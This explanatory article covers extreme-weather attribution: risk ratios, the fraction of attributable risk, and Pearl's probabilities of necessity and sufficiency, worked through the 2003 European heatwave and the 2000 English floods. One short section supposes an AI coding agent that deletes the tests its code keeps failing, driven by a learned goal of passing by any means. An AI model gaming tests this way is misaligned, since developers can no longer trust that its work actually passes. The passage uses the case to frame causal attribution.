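# Risk ratios and the fraction of attributable risk, from extreme weather to AI failures

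## The two probabilities behind an attribution claim

Extreme event attribution is the study of whether, and by how much, human-caused climate change altered the probability or intensity of a particular heatwave, flood or storm. Many of its findings come from comparing the event's probability in today's climate with its probability in a climate without human emissions. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the risk ratio. The fraction of attributable risk, calculated from the same two probabilities, is the share of today's probability that would disappear without the human influence.

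### Why "did warming cause this heatwave?" is the wrong question

In *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, the first study to apply the method, Stott, Stone and Allen (2004) called it an ill-posed question whether climate change had caused that heatwave "in a simple deterministic sense". If a cause were deterministic, the heatwave would always happen when the cause was present and never when it was absent. Warming is not such a cause, because severe heatwaves occurred before industrialization and many summers in today's warmer climate pass without one. A stalled area of high pressure, dry soil and the right time of year have to coincide, and chance plays a large part in whether they do. Pall and colleagues (2011) also used the term "ill-posed" in writing about British floods, because many untraceable factors, human and natural, may have contributed to any individual event.

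The opposite answer, that climate change played some part in the event, would fit every event and so tell us nothing about this one. As the National Academies' *Attribution of Extreme Weather Events in the Context of Climate Change* (2016) pointed out, all weather now happens in a climate that people have changed.

For years climate scientists said they could not attribute any single event to climate change. The 2016 committee judged that this no longer held as a blanket statement, because researchers could now estimate how much human influence had changed the probability of a given kind of event. They can also estimate how much climate change altered an event's intensity. Smiley, Singh and colleagues, in *How do scientists know if climate change made a heat wave*, give the example of Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. Climate change increased its rainfall by roughly 20% to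 38%. That percentage measures a change in intensity, while the risk ratio and the fraction of attributable risk describe a change in probability.

### One event, two worlds

A probability is assigned to an event that either happens or does not. Paciorek, Stone and Wehner (2018), in *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather*, define the event as a measured quantity, such as rainfall or river runoff, exceeding a cutoff. For example, "last July's heatwave" might become "a July mean temperature above 25 °C over this region".

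This definition makes the problem tractable, but the result then concerns all Julys above 25 °C, including last July, whatever weather produced them. Researchers also have to choose how to define the event. One team may measure a drought by lack of rain, another by dry soil and a third by low rivers, so each will estimate the probability of a different event.

The *factual world* includes the suspected cause, which for climate means the greenhouse gases that people have emitted. The *counterfactual world* is the same world with that cause removed. Climate modellers hold the human drivers at a pre-industrial level, such as that in 1850, and let volcanoes and the sun vary as they did in reality, so the eruption of Mount Pinatubo cools both worlds. The event has probability p1 in the factual world and p0 in the counterfactual world.

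Nobody can count heatwaves in the counterfactual world. Old weather records offer a partial substitute, since greenhouse gas concentrations were much lower several decades ago, but the records are often too short to show how the frequency of a rare event has changed. Most studies therefore rely on climate models to some extent. A climate model is deterministic, so a run from one starting state produces one July, which is either above 25 °C or not. To estimate a probability, modellers run the model many times from slightly different starting states, and the small differences grow into different weather. This collection of runs is called an *ensemble* (some ensembles also combine different models). The simplest estimate of the probability is the fraction of runs in which the event occurs.

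### A worked example

Suppose an invented region has 4,000 simulated Julys in each world. In the factual ensemble, 40 of them exceed 25 °C, so p1 is 40/4,000, or 0.01. In the counterfactual ensemble, 10 do, so p0 is 10/4,000, or 0.0025.

The *return period* is the average time between events, or 1 divided by the yearly probability. Here it is 100 years in the factual world and 400 years in the counterfactual one. The term misleads people because it suggests that events happen on a schedule. In a steady climate, a 100-year event has a 1% chance of happening each year, even if it happened the year before, and about a 63% chance of happening at least once in a given century.

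The *risk ratio* is p1 divided by p0:

0.01 / 0.0025 = 4

The *fraction of attributable risk* (FAR) is 1 minus p0/p1:

1 − 0.0025 / 0.01 = 0.75

Over 400 years, such a July would occur four times on average in the factual climate and once in the counterfactual climate. Three of the four are extra, although we cannot tell which three. Similarly, according to lecture slides from the University of Oxford, if human influence doubles the risk of a flood and the flood occurs, human influence is "to blame" for half the risk. Under further assumptions, FAR also equals the probability of necessity, which is the probability that this particular event would not have occurred without the cause.

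A small shift in the average temperature can greatly change the probability of extreme heat, so a FAR of 0.75 does not mean that warming supplied three quarters of the heat. If July temperatures in the invented region follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 °C, a warming of about 1 °C would turn the 400-year event into a 100-year event.

The calculation is also imprecise, because ten events is a small count and another 4,000 simulations might well have produced seven or fourteen. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 8 for this risk ratio, and so 0.5 to 0.88 for FAR. Paciorek and colleagues describe ensembles of 50, 100 or 400 runs as typical for such analyses. With 400 runs in each world, the invented counterfactual ensemble would have a 37% chance of containing no events, in which case the estimated p0 would be zero and the estimated ratio infinite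 (or undefined, if the factual ensemble had none either). Paciorek and colleagues recommend statistical methods that still yield a confidence interval when the counterfactual count is zero.

More runs would reduce the sampling error, but even an infinitely large ensemble, which would have none, could give the wrong ratio if the model's climate differs from the real one.

### Why FAR flattens

Since p0/p1 is the inverse of the risk ratio, FAR equals 1 − 1/(risk ratio). It can approach 1 but reaches it only if the event is impossible without the cause. In the table, the event always happens once in 100 years today but becomes progressively rarer in the counterfactual world.

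| Return period without human influence | Risk ratio | FAR |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 | 0 |
| 200 years | 2 | 0.5 |
| 400 years | 4 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 years | 10 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 years | 100 | 0.99 |
| 100,000 years | 1,000 | 0.999 |

FAR rises by 0.75 between the first and third rows, but by only 0.009 between the last two, where the risk ratio rises by 900. Estimates of p0 are usually less certain than estimates of p1, and for a very rare event they can be wrong by a factor of ten. If the true risk ratio is somewhere between 100 and 1,000, FAR is at least 0.99, which is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the event depended on warming. FAR is a poor way to compare two such events, because its values will be nearly the same even if the risk ratios are far apart.

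FAR is also hard to interpret when the cause makes an event rarer, as warming does with cold spells. If a cold spell has become four times less frequent, its risk ratio is 0.25 and its FAR is −3, which cannot be read as a fraction. On a logarithmic scale, the risk ratios for a fourfold increase and a fourfold decrease are equally far from zero, which is one reason Paciorek and colleagues work with the risk ratio.

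### From smokers to summers

Epidemiologists used this arithmetic first. Suppose smokers develop a disease at four times the rate of otherwise similar non-smokers. Three quarters of the smokers' cases are then beyond what the non-smokers' rate would have produced, and that share is the *attributable fraction*. A doctor cannot tell which patients belong to that share, and nobody can divide a single death into a part due to smoking and a part due to bad luck. *Operational attribution*, an undated set of slides, applied the idea to weather and advised treating weather events "as indivisible, like deaths".

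The published work begins with *Liability for climate change* (2003), a two-page commentary in *Nature* in which Allen asked whether it would ever be possible to sue anyone for damaging the climate. According to Paciorek and colleagues (2018), he suggested that concepts from epidemiology and environmental law would also suit the climate. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) credits him with the formula for FAR. Paciorek and colleagues, who include Stone, credit Stone and Allen (2005) with formally introducing FAR and the risk ratio. The 2005 paper also proposed ways of estimating them with the tools then available. In 2026, Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, counted dozens of cases against energy companies, including a wrongful death suit over the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave.

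Unlike epidemiologists, who can observe thousands of smokers and thousands of nonsmokers, climate scientists have only one Earth, and all of it has been exposed to human influence. They therefore have to simulate the control group on a computer. The 2016 committee concluded that a risk ratio from a model is only as good as the model's ability to simulate both the event and how human influence changes it.

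### What the field can attribute in 2026

That condition largely explains which results climate scientists trust. The latest assessment, the National Academies' *Attribution of Extreme Weather and Climate Events and Their Impacts* (2026), updates a 2016 volume. The accompanying news release, *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026), says the committee has most confidence in results for extreme heat, extreme cold, and other events that a warming atmosphere strongly influences, such as large-scale heavy rainfall. It has least confidence where observations are scarce and where the event depends on small-scale processes that global models represent poorly. Thunderstorms and tornadoes are the main examples.

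The top and bottom of this ranking have hardly changed since 2016, when heat and cold also came first and severe convective storms, which include thunderstorms and tornadoes, were among the events with little or no confidence. Heat ranks high because it is directly linked to warming, temperature records are long, and models reproduce it reasonably well. Tornadoes are far too small for global models to resolve, and their records are patchy. Low confidence reflects these limits in the evidence and does not mean that warming has no effect on tornadoes.

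Accounts of the middle of the ranking differ. Eos reported low confidence in attributing specific hurricanes and wildfires. Smiley and colleagues, all four members of the committee, wrote that confidence is "relatively high" for the contribution of climate change to tropical cyclones. Inside Climate News' *As Climate Extremes Collide, Attribution Science Evolves* reports that the chair, James Hurrell of Colorado State University, listed tropical storm intensity and dangerous fire weather among the areas of high confidence. VX News' *National Academies of Science, Engineering, and Medicine Attributes Extreme Weather*, a paraphrase of the committee's summary, places droughts, tropical cyclones and wildfires in the middle. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the event is defined. How hard a hurricane rains depends fairly directly on how warm and moist the air is, but whether it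 forms and where it goes depend on many other factors. Similarly, dangerous fire weather requires only hot, dry, windy conditions, while a particular fire also needs fuel and a spark.

The climate scientist Michael Mann thinks the committee did not go far enough. In *Comments on National Academy of Sciences Report on Climate Change* (2026), he argues that current models poorly represent a mechanism that lets waves in the summer jet stream grow and stall, holding heat or rain over one place for days. His group found that such episodes have tripled over half a century and linked the increase to warming. The committee wrote that nobody had yet "definitively linked" the two. If Mann is right, attribution studies underestimate the human contribution to persistent summer extremes, including some heat extremes, the category where confidence is highest. But most of the evidence he cites for this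 comes from his own group, and the committee did accept that missing atmospheric dynamics are a source of uncertainty.

### The same question about an AI system

Suppose an AI agent working on a programming task deletes the tests that its code kept failing. Its developers suspect a *learned goal*, an aim that training may have put into the model and that would explain its behaviour across situations, such as getting a passing mark by any means. They want to know how much less probable the failure would have been without that goal. Here p1 is the probability of the failure in the model as it is, p0 is the probability in the same model with only the goal removed, and FAR is again 1 minus p0/p1. Developers can estimate p1 by running the agent on the task many times, if the failure is not too rare. To estimate p0, they would need a model that lacks the suspected goal but is otherwise unchanged.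 As of October 2026, no published study appears to report a FAR for such a case.

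## The European heatwave of 2003: the attributable fraction and its causal meaning

The summer of 2003 was Europe's hottest since reliable records began, about 2.3 °C above the long-term average over much of the continent. Crops failed, rivers ran low, and estimates of the death toll range from about 30,000 to more than 70,000. In a 2004 study, Stott, Stone and Allen put the fraction of attributable risk at 0.75. They found that human activity had more than doubled the risk of such summers, but the press release was titled *Human Activity to Blame For 2003 Heatwave* (2004). A decade later, a group that included the computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out when an increase in risk justifies assigning blame.

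### How the 2004 study estimated the risk

Stott and colleagues averaged temperature over the whole summer and a large part of continental Europe and the Mediterranean. They defined the event as a summer more than 1.6 °C above the 1961–1990 average, a threshold that, according to the IPCC, only 2003 had crossed since the record began in 1851. The threshold was lower than the 2003 temperature itself; a summer that hot would have been much rarer, and its probability harder to estimate. *Dramatically increasing chance of extremely hot summers since the 2003 European heatwave*, a 2014 follow-up on a smaller area, put the return period of the temperature observed in 2003 at thousands of years in the late twentieth-century climate.

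They then had to work out how much of the region's warming was human. A climate model may simulate the pattern of warming correctly but get its size wrong, and attribution researchers usually correct for this with a regression. Hannart and Naveau (2017), in *Probabilities of causation of climate changes*, give the general form. With one human and one natural influence, it is:

observed change = β1 × simulated human effect + β2 × simulated natural effect + random variability

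A β1 of 1 means the model has the human effect about right, while 1.2 means the simulated effect must be increased by 20% to match the observations. Stott and colleagues used the HadCM3 model and concluded that human influence had likely warmed the region's summers, and that natural influences could not account for the change. After scaling the simulated human effect to the observations, they could estimate the average summer temperature with and without human influence.

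A heatwave is far from the average, though, and few simulated summers get that hot. So they fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, a family of curves for values beyond a high cutoff, to the hottest summers in each ensemble. The fitted curves gave p1 and p0 for the climate of the 1990s.

Because the inputs were uncertain, the study produced a range of possible FARs, with a mean of 0.75, which corresponds to a fourfold increase in risk. Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change* gives the range as 0.5 to 0.9, or a risk ratio between 2 and 10. The study's main claim, based on the lower end of that range, was that human influence had "very likely" (a probability of at least 90%) more than doubled the risk.

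This calculation assumed that warming had shifted summer temperatures upwards without making them more variable. The IPCC cited some evidence that European summers had become slightly more variable since 1961, perhaps partly because drier soils amplify heat. Greater variability would make extreme summers even more frequent. The IPCC also noted that slow natural changes in the Atlantic might have contributed to the region's temperatures. The result is for a whole summer over half a continent and does not apply to the worst days of August in one city. Studying those would require a model with finer resolution and a better treatment of the land surface.

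### Necessary and sufficient causes

When the IPCC reported the 2004 result in 2007, it still held that scientists could attribute a change in the heatwave's probability but not the heatwave itself. In *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (2015), Hannart, Pearl and colleagues thought this too cautious and said the problem was that the field had no definition of "cause". Without one, it was hard to answer an argument they attribute to Trenberth (2012), that every weather event has many causes, so nobody can say that carbon dioxide, or anything else, caused it.

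Their definition goes back to David Hume, for whom a cause was something without which the effect would never have existed. Pearl had turned this idea into three probabilities:

- The *probability of necessity* (PN) is the probability that the event would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred.
- The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) is the probability that the cause would have produced the event, given that neither occurred.
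- The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS) is the probability that the event would occur with the cause and would not occur without it.

To write these as formulas, let Y1 be the outcome when someone imposes the cause and Y0 the outcome when someone removes it, with 1 for the event and 0 for no event:

PN = P(Y0 = 0, given that the cause was present and the event occurred)

PS = P(Y1 = 1, given that the cause was absent and the event did not occur)

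PNS = P(Y1 = 1 and Y0 = 0)

Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, illustrates the difference with a house fire. Someone strikes a match and the house burns down. The fire needed both the match and oxygen, so PN is 1 for each. We blame the match because it has a much higher PS. PS is close to 1 for the match, because an ordinary room almost always contains oxygen, and close to 0 for oxygen, because letting air into an airless room starts a fire only if someone happens to be striking a match.

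The example also counters Trenberth's argument. An event can have many necessary causes, and finding one does not rule out the others. As Hannart and colleagues point out, his argument works only if a cause must be both necessary and sufficient, a much stricter standard than people usually apply.

### Getting from p1 and p0 to PN

PN depends on what would have happened in the same summer without human influence. No ensemble can show that directly, because an ensemble gives only the proportion of summers that are hot with and without human influence. Two assumptions make it possible to calculate PN from those proportions.

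*Exogeneity* means that the cause is set from outside the system, so that observing it and imposing it give the same probabilities. A barometer reading is not exogenous, because rain is more likely when the needle falls, but pushing the needle down does not make it rain. Greenhouse gas concentrations in a climate model are exogenous because the modeller sets them. The assumption is much harder to satisfy in epidemiology. Suppose that 4% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers develop a disease, but that the smokers work in dirtier jobs and 2% of them would have developed it even if they had not smoked. Comparing the two groups' rates gives a PN of 0.75, while the correct value is 0.5.

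*Monotonicity* means that the cause never prevents an event that would have happened without it. To see what this adds, sort all possible summers by what would happen in each world:

| Kind of summer | With human influence | Without human influence | Share of summers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot anyway | hot | hot | a |
| Made hot | hot | not hot | c |
| Kept from being hot | not hot | hot | d |
| Not hot either way | not hot | not hot | n |

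In the factual world, p1 = a + c, where a is the share of summers that would have been hot anyway and c is the share that human influence made hot. In the counterfactual world, p0 = a + d, where d is the share that human influence kept from being hot. Under monotonicity d is zero, so a = p0 and c = p1 − p0.

PN is the share of hot summers in the factual world that human influence made hot:

PN = c/p1 = (p1 − p0)/p1 = 1 − p0/p1

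This is the formula for FAR. PS starts from the summers that are not hot in the counterfactual world, a share of 1 − p0, and asks how many of them human influence would make hot:

PS = c/(1 − p0) = (p1 − p0)/(1 − p0) = 1 − (1 − p1)/(1 − p0)

PNS is c, or p1 − p0. Dividing c by p1 or by 1 − p0 cannot make it smaller, so PNS never exceeds either of the other two. Hannart and Naveau therefore treat it as the conservative measure. A high PNS guarantees that the cause is both necessary and sufficient, but a cause with a low PNS may still be strongly necessary or strongly sufficient.

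### If the cause sometimes prevents the event

Without monotonicity, d may be greater than zero, and c becomes p1 − p0 + d. The formulas above then give only the lowest possible values of PN, PS and PNS. There is also an upper limit, because c cannot exceed the share of summers that are hot in the factual world, p1, or the share that are not hot in the counterfactual world, 1 − p0. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, proved that under exogeneity the best possible bounds on PN are:

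1 − p0/p1 ≤ PN ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)/p1

If p0 is larger than p1, the lower bound is 0. For a rare event, p1 is far smaller than 1 − p0, so the upper bound is 1.

A guessing game that Pearl describes shows how far FAR can fall below PN. A player wins a dollar by correctly guessing the toss of a fair coin. Guessing heads wins half the time, and so does guessing tails, so the risk ratio is 1 and FAR is 0. But a player who guessed heads and won would certainly have lost by guessing tails on the same toss, so PN is 1. Someone who counted only wins and losses could not discover this, however many games were played.

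Monotonicity is also a stronger assumption than it may look. *Climate extreme event attribution using multivariate peaks-over-thresholds modeling and counterfactual theory* (2019) describes it as the event being more likely when the cause is present. But a cause can make the event more likely on average and still prevent it in some cases. If p1 were lower than p0, exogeneity and monotonicity could not both hold, but a higher p1 does not establish monotonicity. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) calls the assumption plausible but untestable.

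Hannart and colleagues defend monotonicity on physical grounds. It would fail only if a heatwave could occur without the extra greenhouse gases and disappear when they were added, with everything else unchanged. They consider this unrealistic for a broad class of events.

 

This defence depends on what counts as the same summer in both worlds. Without a century of emissions, 2003 would have had different storms and different areas of high pressure, just as two runs of an ensemble do. If the weather in the two worlds were unrelated, a summer that was hot in one would almost never be hot in the other, and PN would be 1 − p0, which is close to 1 for any rare event. PN would also be close to 1 for a butterfly that disturbed the weather without changing the risk. Avoiding this result requires holding the summer's weather pattern fixed and removing only the warming. Monotonicity is then reasonable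 for hot summers, because the same weather in a cooler climate gives a cooler summer.

### The numbers for 2003

Hannart and colleagues applied the formulas to the 2004 study. Its fitted curves gave a return period of 100 to 1,000 years with human influence and 350 to 2,500 years without it. From these wide ranges they picked 125 and 1,250 years as an illustration, so p1 is 0.008 and p0 is 0.0008.

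In 10,000 summers, that means 80 hot ones with human influence and 8 without. Under monotonicity, 8 of the 80 would have been hot anyway and human influence made the other 72 hot:

PN = 72/80 = 0.9

PS = 72/9,992 = 0.0072

They concluded that carbon dioxide emissions were very likely a necessary cause of the heatwave and almost certainly not a sufficient one. If monotonicity fails, human influence could have caused as many as 80 hot summers, so PN lies between 0.9 and 1 and PS between 0.0072 and 0.0080. The monotonicity assumption matters little here because so few summers are hot in the counterfactual world.

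The choice of return periods matters more. The chosen pair implies a tenfold increase in risk, which is at the top of the 2004 study's range and well above its mean of a fourfold increase. If p1 stays at 0.008 and the increase is fourfold, PN falls to 0.75, which the IPCC calls "likely" (at least 66%) rather than "very likely". The 2004 study also compared worlds with and without all human influences on climate, so the conclusion should refer to all human influences, not just carbon dioxide.

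Hannart and colleagues see an advantage in PN being a probability. Scientists could state how likely it is that emissions caused the heatwave, which is easier to understand than 90% confidence that the risk at least doubled. But a PN calculated from one chosen pair of return periods leaves out the uncertainty about those periods. Averaging over the possible values, as the 2004 study did for FAR, accounts for this uncertainty at least roughly and gives 0.75.

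### One summer or two hundred years

PS is tiny partly because the event has to happen in one particular year. An insurer whose contract covers only 2003 needs that definition, but someone planning for the long term has no special interest in 2003. Hannart and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for a different event, at least one such summer in the 200 years ending in 2003. If a hot summer has probability p every year, and each year is independent of the others, the probability of at least one is:

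1 − (1 − p)^200

This gives a probability of 0.148 in the counterfactual world and 0.799 in the factual one, so PN is 0.81 and PS is 0.76. The paper rounds both to 0.8 and concludes that emissions are likely both a necessary and a sufficient cause. That is true of each property separately, but the probability that emissions are both at once, PNS, is 0.65, just short of "likely".

The formula also requires stationarity, meaning that the yearly probability stays the same throughout. This is a fair approximation in the counterfactual world but false in the factual one, because it assumes that human influence on summers was as strong in the early nineteenth century as in 2003. The 2014 follow-up shows how fast the probability can change. In the area it studied, the expected frequency of summers above the older threshold rose from two a century in the early 2000s to two a decade.

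Hannart and colleagues acknowledge the problem and expect a more realistic calculation to lower PN slightly and PS perhaps a great deal. The last row of the table shows the result of a rough test in which the yearly probability is 0.0008 for the first 150 years and 0.008 for the last 50.

| Event | p0 | p1 | PN | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot summer in 2003, tenfold increase | 0.0008 | 0.008 | 0.90 | 0.0072 | 0.0072 |
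| Hot summer in 2003, fourfold increase | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.75 | 0.0060 | 0.0060 |
| At least one in 200 years, constant probability | 0.148 | 0.799 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| At least one in 200 years, increase only in the last 50 | 0.148 | 0.406 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

PN remains above one half, but emissions are no longer a likely sufficient cause. Most of the probability of sufficiency in the published calculation came from treating every year of a two-century period as if it had been as warm as the end of that period.

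### What a court needs and what a planner needs

Hannart and colleagues imagine a man who fires a gun in a public place that looks deserted. The bullet hits someone a kilometre away. The victim would have been unharmed if the man had not fired, so PN is close to 1. PS is close to 0, since a shot from that distance would almost always miss. A court would probably still convict him, because legal responsibility depends on whether the harm would have happened without the act.

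In a civil case the claimant usually has to show that this is more likely than not, so PN must exceed one half. Under exogeneity and monotonicity, PN equals 1 − p0/p1, which exceeds one half exactly when the risk ratio exceeds 2. Some American courts have reasoned this way. In *Cook v. United States*, a 1982 case about swine flu vaccination and Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, the court held that if vaccination more than doubled the risk, a given case among the vaccinated was more likely than not due to the vaccine (quoted on the legal blog Schachtman Law, 2011). The blog also lists a 1999 appeal ruling in the *TMI* litigation that rejected a trial court's "doubling dose" analysis. In Britain, where the civil standard is also above 50%, a Royal Statistical Society note records a barrister's concern that doubling of risk was becoming proof of causation "without more", even though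 judges had expressed caution about epidemiological evidence.

Tian and Pearl regard the doubling rule as conservative if there is no confounding, meaning no third factor that distorts the comparison. A ratio above 2 then guarantees a PN above one half, but PN can still be above one half when the ratio is below 2, because without monotonicity the formula gives only a lower bound. The 2004 estimate for the 2003 heatwave satisfies the rule, but it covers all human influence, and no single defendant is responsible for all of that.

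Hannart and colleagues argue that planning for the future requires both probabilities. PN helps planners judge what cutting emissions would achieve, because it concerns whether removing the cause would prevent the event. PS helps them judge the harm from continuing to emit, because it concerns whether the cause will produce the event. For a rare event, PS is almost equal to p1 − p0, the extra probability each year. A PS of 0.0072 therefore means about seven additional hot summers per thousand years, which may be worth preparing for if each one kills tens of thousands of people.

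### The epidemiologists' objection

In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (1988), the epidemiologists Greenland and Robins warned against reading an attributable fraction as a probability of causation, long before anyone applied these ideas to heatwaves. They distinguish the *excess fraction*, the share of cases that would not have occurred without an exposure, from the *etiologic fraction*, the share of cases to which the exposure contributed. The two fractions differ when an exposure brings forward a disease that the patient would have developed later anyway.

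Their main example concerns soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, and 18 would have done so without the radiation. The excess fraction is 6/24, or 0.25. The radiation may have caused six leukaemias and had no effect on the other 18. Or it may have made every case appear five years early, including six that would otherwise have appeared just after the 20 years ended. The etiologic fraction is 0.25 in the first situation and 1 in the second, yet the numbers of cases are identical. Only knowledge of how radiation causes leukaemia could distinguish the two, so a larger study would not help.

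A court that awards compensation only when the excess fraction is above 50% would deny it to all 24 soldiers, even if radiation had shortened each soldier's healthy life by five years. Greenland and Robins concluded that using the excess fraction in such cases is biased against the claimant.

Tian and Pearl agree that the attributable fraction is only a statistical comparison until someone adds causal assumptions, and that researchers rarely state them. They prove that it equals PN under exogeneity and monotonicity. This is correct for PN as they define it, the probability that an event that followed exposure would not have occurred at all within the period without the exposure. In the leukaemia example PN is 0.25 in both situations, the same as the excess fraction. The proof therefore establishes when FAR equals PN, but not whether a court should use PN or the etiologic fraction. For a disease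 that an exposure can hasten, Greenland and Robins make the stronger case, which is for the etiologic fraction.

The objection has less force for the summer of 2003, because the event is defined by one season and warming could not have brought it forward from a later year. It applies again when the period is long. Greenland and Robins point out that rabies killed its victims in the nineteenth century, yet its excess fraction for deaths within 120 years is zero, because everyone would have died by then anyway. Similarly, if the period for "at least one hot summer" grows from 200 to 5,000 years, PN falls from 0.81 to about 0.02, because such a summer would almost certainly have occurred in that time without human influence.

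Warming can make a single summer hotter even if that summer would have passed the threshold anyway. In the tenfold example, 8 of the 80 hot summers would have passed 1.6 °C without human influence. PN counts those 8 as not caused by human influence, even though it made them hotter.

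## The English and Welsh floods of autumn 2000: simulating a world without warming

Autumn 2000 was the wettest in England and Wales since records began in 1766. Floods in October and November damaged nearly 10,000 properties and cost insurers about £1.3 billion. In *Anthropogenic greenhouse gas contribution to flood risk in England and Wales* (2011), Pall, Aina and colleagues estimated how much greenhouse gas emissions had raised the risk of flooding.

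Pall and colleagues could not reuse the method from the 2003 heatwave study, which assumed that warming shifts a distribution without changing its variability. Floods come from individual storms that a coarse climate model cannot resolve, and warming may change how variable those storms are. A quick estimate, which scaled the observed rainfall down because cooler air holds less water vapour, implied that emissions had made severe daily rain about 33% more probable. But flooding also depends on storm tracks and how wet the ground is, so Pall and colleagues simulated the whole autumn with and without warming.

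### Building the counterfactual autumn

Their model simulated only the atmosphere and needed the state of the sea as an input. For the factual world they supplied the sea surface temperatures and sea ice observed from April 2000 to March 2001, along with the greenhouse gases and other pollutants of the time. They then made three changes to produce the counterfactual world:

1. They reduced greenhouse gases to their 1900 levels.
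2. They subtracted from the sea surface temperatures the warming that greenhouse gases had caused during the twentieth century.
3. They adjusted the sea ice to suit the cooler water, using a straight-line relationship between ice cover and temperature fitted to observations.

Everything else stayed the same, including ozone and sulphate pollution, which cools the climate. The FAR therefore covers only greenhouse gases, not all human influence.

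The second change was the hardest, because there are no measurements of the ocean as it would have been in 2000 without emissions. Pall and colleagues took maps of the warming from four *coupled* models, which simulate the ocean and atmosphere together. For each map, they used a regression against historical observations, similar to the one in the 2003 study, to estimate a range of plausible sizes for the warming. They chose ten equally probable sizes from each range, which gave them 40 versions of the cooler ocean.

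Each run began in April, because a wet spring had preceded the floods, and each had slightly different starting temperatures. Within about two simulated weeks the runs had almost completely diverged. The supercomputers available to the team could not handle so many runs, so members of the public ran the model on their own computers through climateprediction.net. They completed 2,268 factual runs and 8,557 counterfactual ones, with just over 200 for each counterfactual version of the ocean.

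Finally, the team turned rain into river flow by passing each run's daily rainfall to a runoff model calibrated on 11 river catchments. The model tracked water stored in the ground, so past rain affected later runoff. They defined the event as daily runoff above 0.41 mm, the highest value the model produced for autumn 2000 when given rainfall reconstructed from observations. The event is therefore a day of high simulated runoff across England and Wales, which stands in for the floods.

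### How much the emissions raised the risk

In nine out of ten cases, emissions increased the risk by more than 20%, and in two out of three by more than 90%. These figures correspond to risk ratios above 1.2 and 1.9, and to FARs above 0.17 and 0.47. The cases cover both the different cooler oceans and chance variation among runs. The increase was statistically significant with all four warming maps, though only at the 10% level. The evidence that emissions raised the risk is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they doubled it, and a civil court might require a doubling.

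The estimate also assumes that any error in the model's flood frequency is the same in both worlds, which Pall and colleagues acknowledged was impossible to test directly.

A later study applied the same design to the heavy rain of Storm Desmond, which flooded northern England and Scotland in December 2015. *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2020) uses this case as a worked example. Rain expected once in 5 years in today's climate would have fallen about once in 10 years without human-caused warming, and the risk ratio was between 1.3 and 3.5.

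### Two other ways to remove the warming

Researchers can also run a coupled model from the nineteenth century onwards, once with all influences and once with natural influences only. The simulated ocean varies differently in each run, with its own El Niños, the warm episodes in the tropical Pacific that occur every few years. Coupled runs therefore give the probability of a flood in the climate of around 2000, averaged over possible ocean conditions. They need a lot of computing time at fine resolution, and an error in the simulated ocean can distort the atmosphere, which may then make the ocean error worse.

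Some teams instead use the early years of a simulation that includes all influences as the counterfactual. For the 2016 drought in south-east Kenya, one coupled model run 16 times gave a risk ratio of 1.4 between 1920 and 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 2.1.

World Weather Attribution, an initiative known for studying extreme events soon after they happen, starts from observations. Philip and colleagues set out its protocol. For temperature, the researchers fit a distribution whose centre moves with the global average:

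centre in a given year = μ0 + α × T

Here T is the global temperature anomaly smoothed over four years, μ0 is the distribution's centre when T is zero, and α is the local change per degree of global change. The fitted distribution gives p1 at today's T and p0 at the T of about 1900.

In the invented region from the first section, if α were 0.8 and global warming were 1.2 °C, the centre would have been 0.96 °C lower in 1900, which again gives a risk ratio of 4.

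Rainfall cannot be negative, so its whole distribution expands or contracts by a percentage instead of shifting. A fit to data from 19 weather stations on the US Gulf Coast gave a return period of about 500 years for the rain that flooded southern Louisiana in August 2016. The risk ratio relative to 1900 was 2.8, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 3.8.

| Counterfactual | What it holds fixed | What it cannot represent |
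|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere model with a cooled ocean | That year's ocean, apart from the subtracted warming | Changes in El Niño due to emissions; effects of the weather on the sea |
| Coupled model with natural influences only | The history of the sun and volcanoes | The actual ocean of one year; storms too small for its grid |
| Regression on global temperature | The shape of the distribution, and its width (for rain, its width relative to its centre) | Local influences that do not follow global temperature, such as irrigation; human and natural warming separately |

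Philip and colleagues accept both kinds of model experiment but avoid designs that reproduce the event's weather more closely. If the conditions were close to ideal for the extreme, any change to them, including cooling, could make it less likely, and this would look like an effect of removing the warming. As a check, they suggest also simulating a warmer world. If the event is less likely there too, the chosen conditions probably favour the event in the present climate.

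### When the answer depends on the year's ocean

A risk ratio calculated with the ocean conditions of 2000 might differ from one calculated with those of 1998, a strong El Niño year. *Quantifying the effect of interannual ocean variability on the attribution* (2016) measured this effect by repeating the experiment for every year from 1982 to 2013. Risser, Stone and colleagues ran an atmosphere model 50 to 400 times for each year in each world and counted unusually hot, cold and wet months in 58 regions. After allowing for the long-term warming trend, they attributed the remaining variation in the risk ratio to the ocean.

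In Peru and Bolivia, for example, extremely hot months would have occurred almost only in large El Niño years, such as 1983 and 1998, without human influence. The counterfactual probability p0 was close to zero in other years, so the risk ratio varied enormously, although it was always well above 1. El Niño also made wet months more likely, but it did so with or without human influence, and the ratio changed much less. In Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, the ocean had little influence on any of the three.

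The ocean's effect on the ratio was roughly 1.5 to 4 times larger in the tropics than elsewhere. Yet for hot and cold months, the choice of year was more likely to change a study's conclusion outside the tropics. Tropical temperatures normally vary little, so warming produces very large risk ratios there. A ratio of 100 is still large if the ocean changes it by a factor of three, but the same change to a ratio of 2 might alter the conclusion. Wet months had no clear geographical pattern, partly because their ratios were already close to 1.

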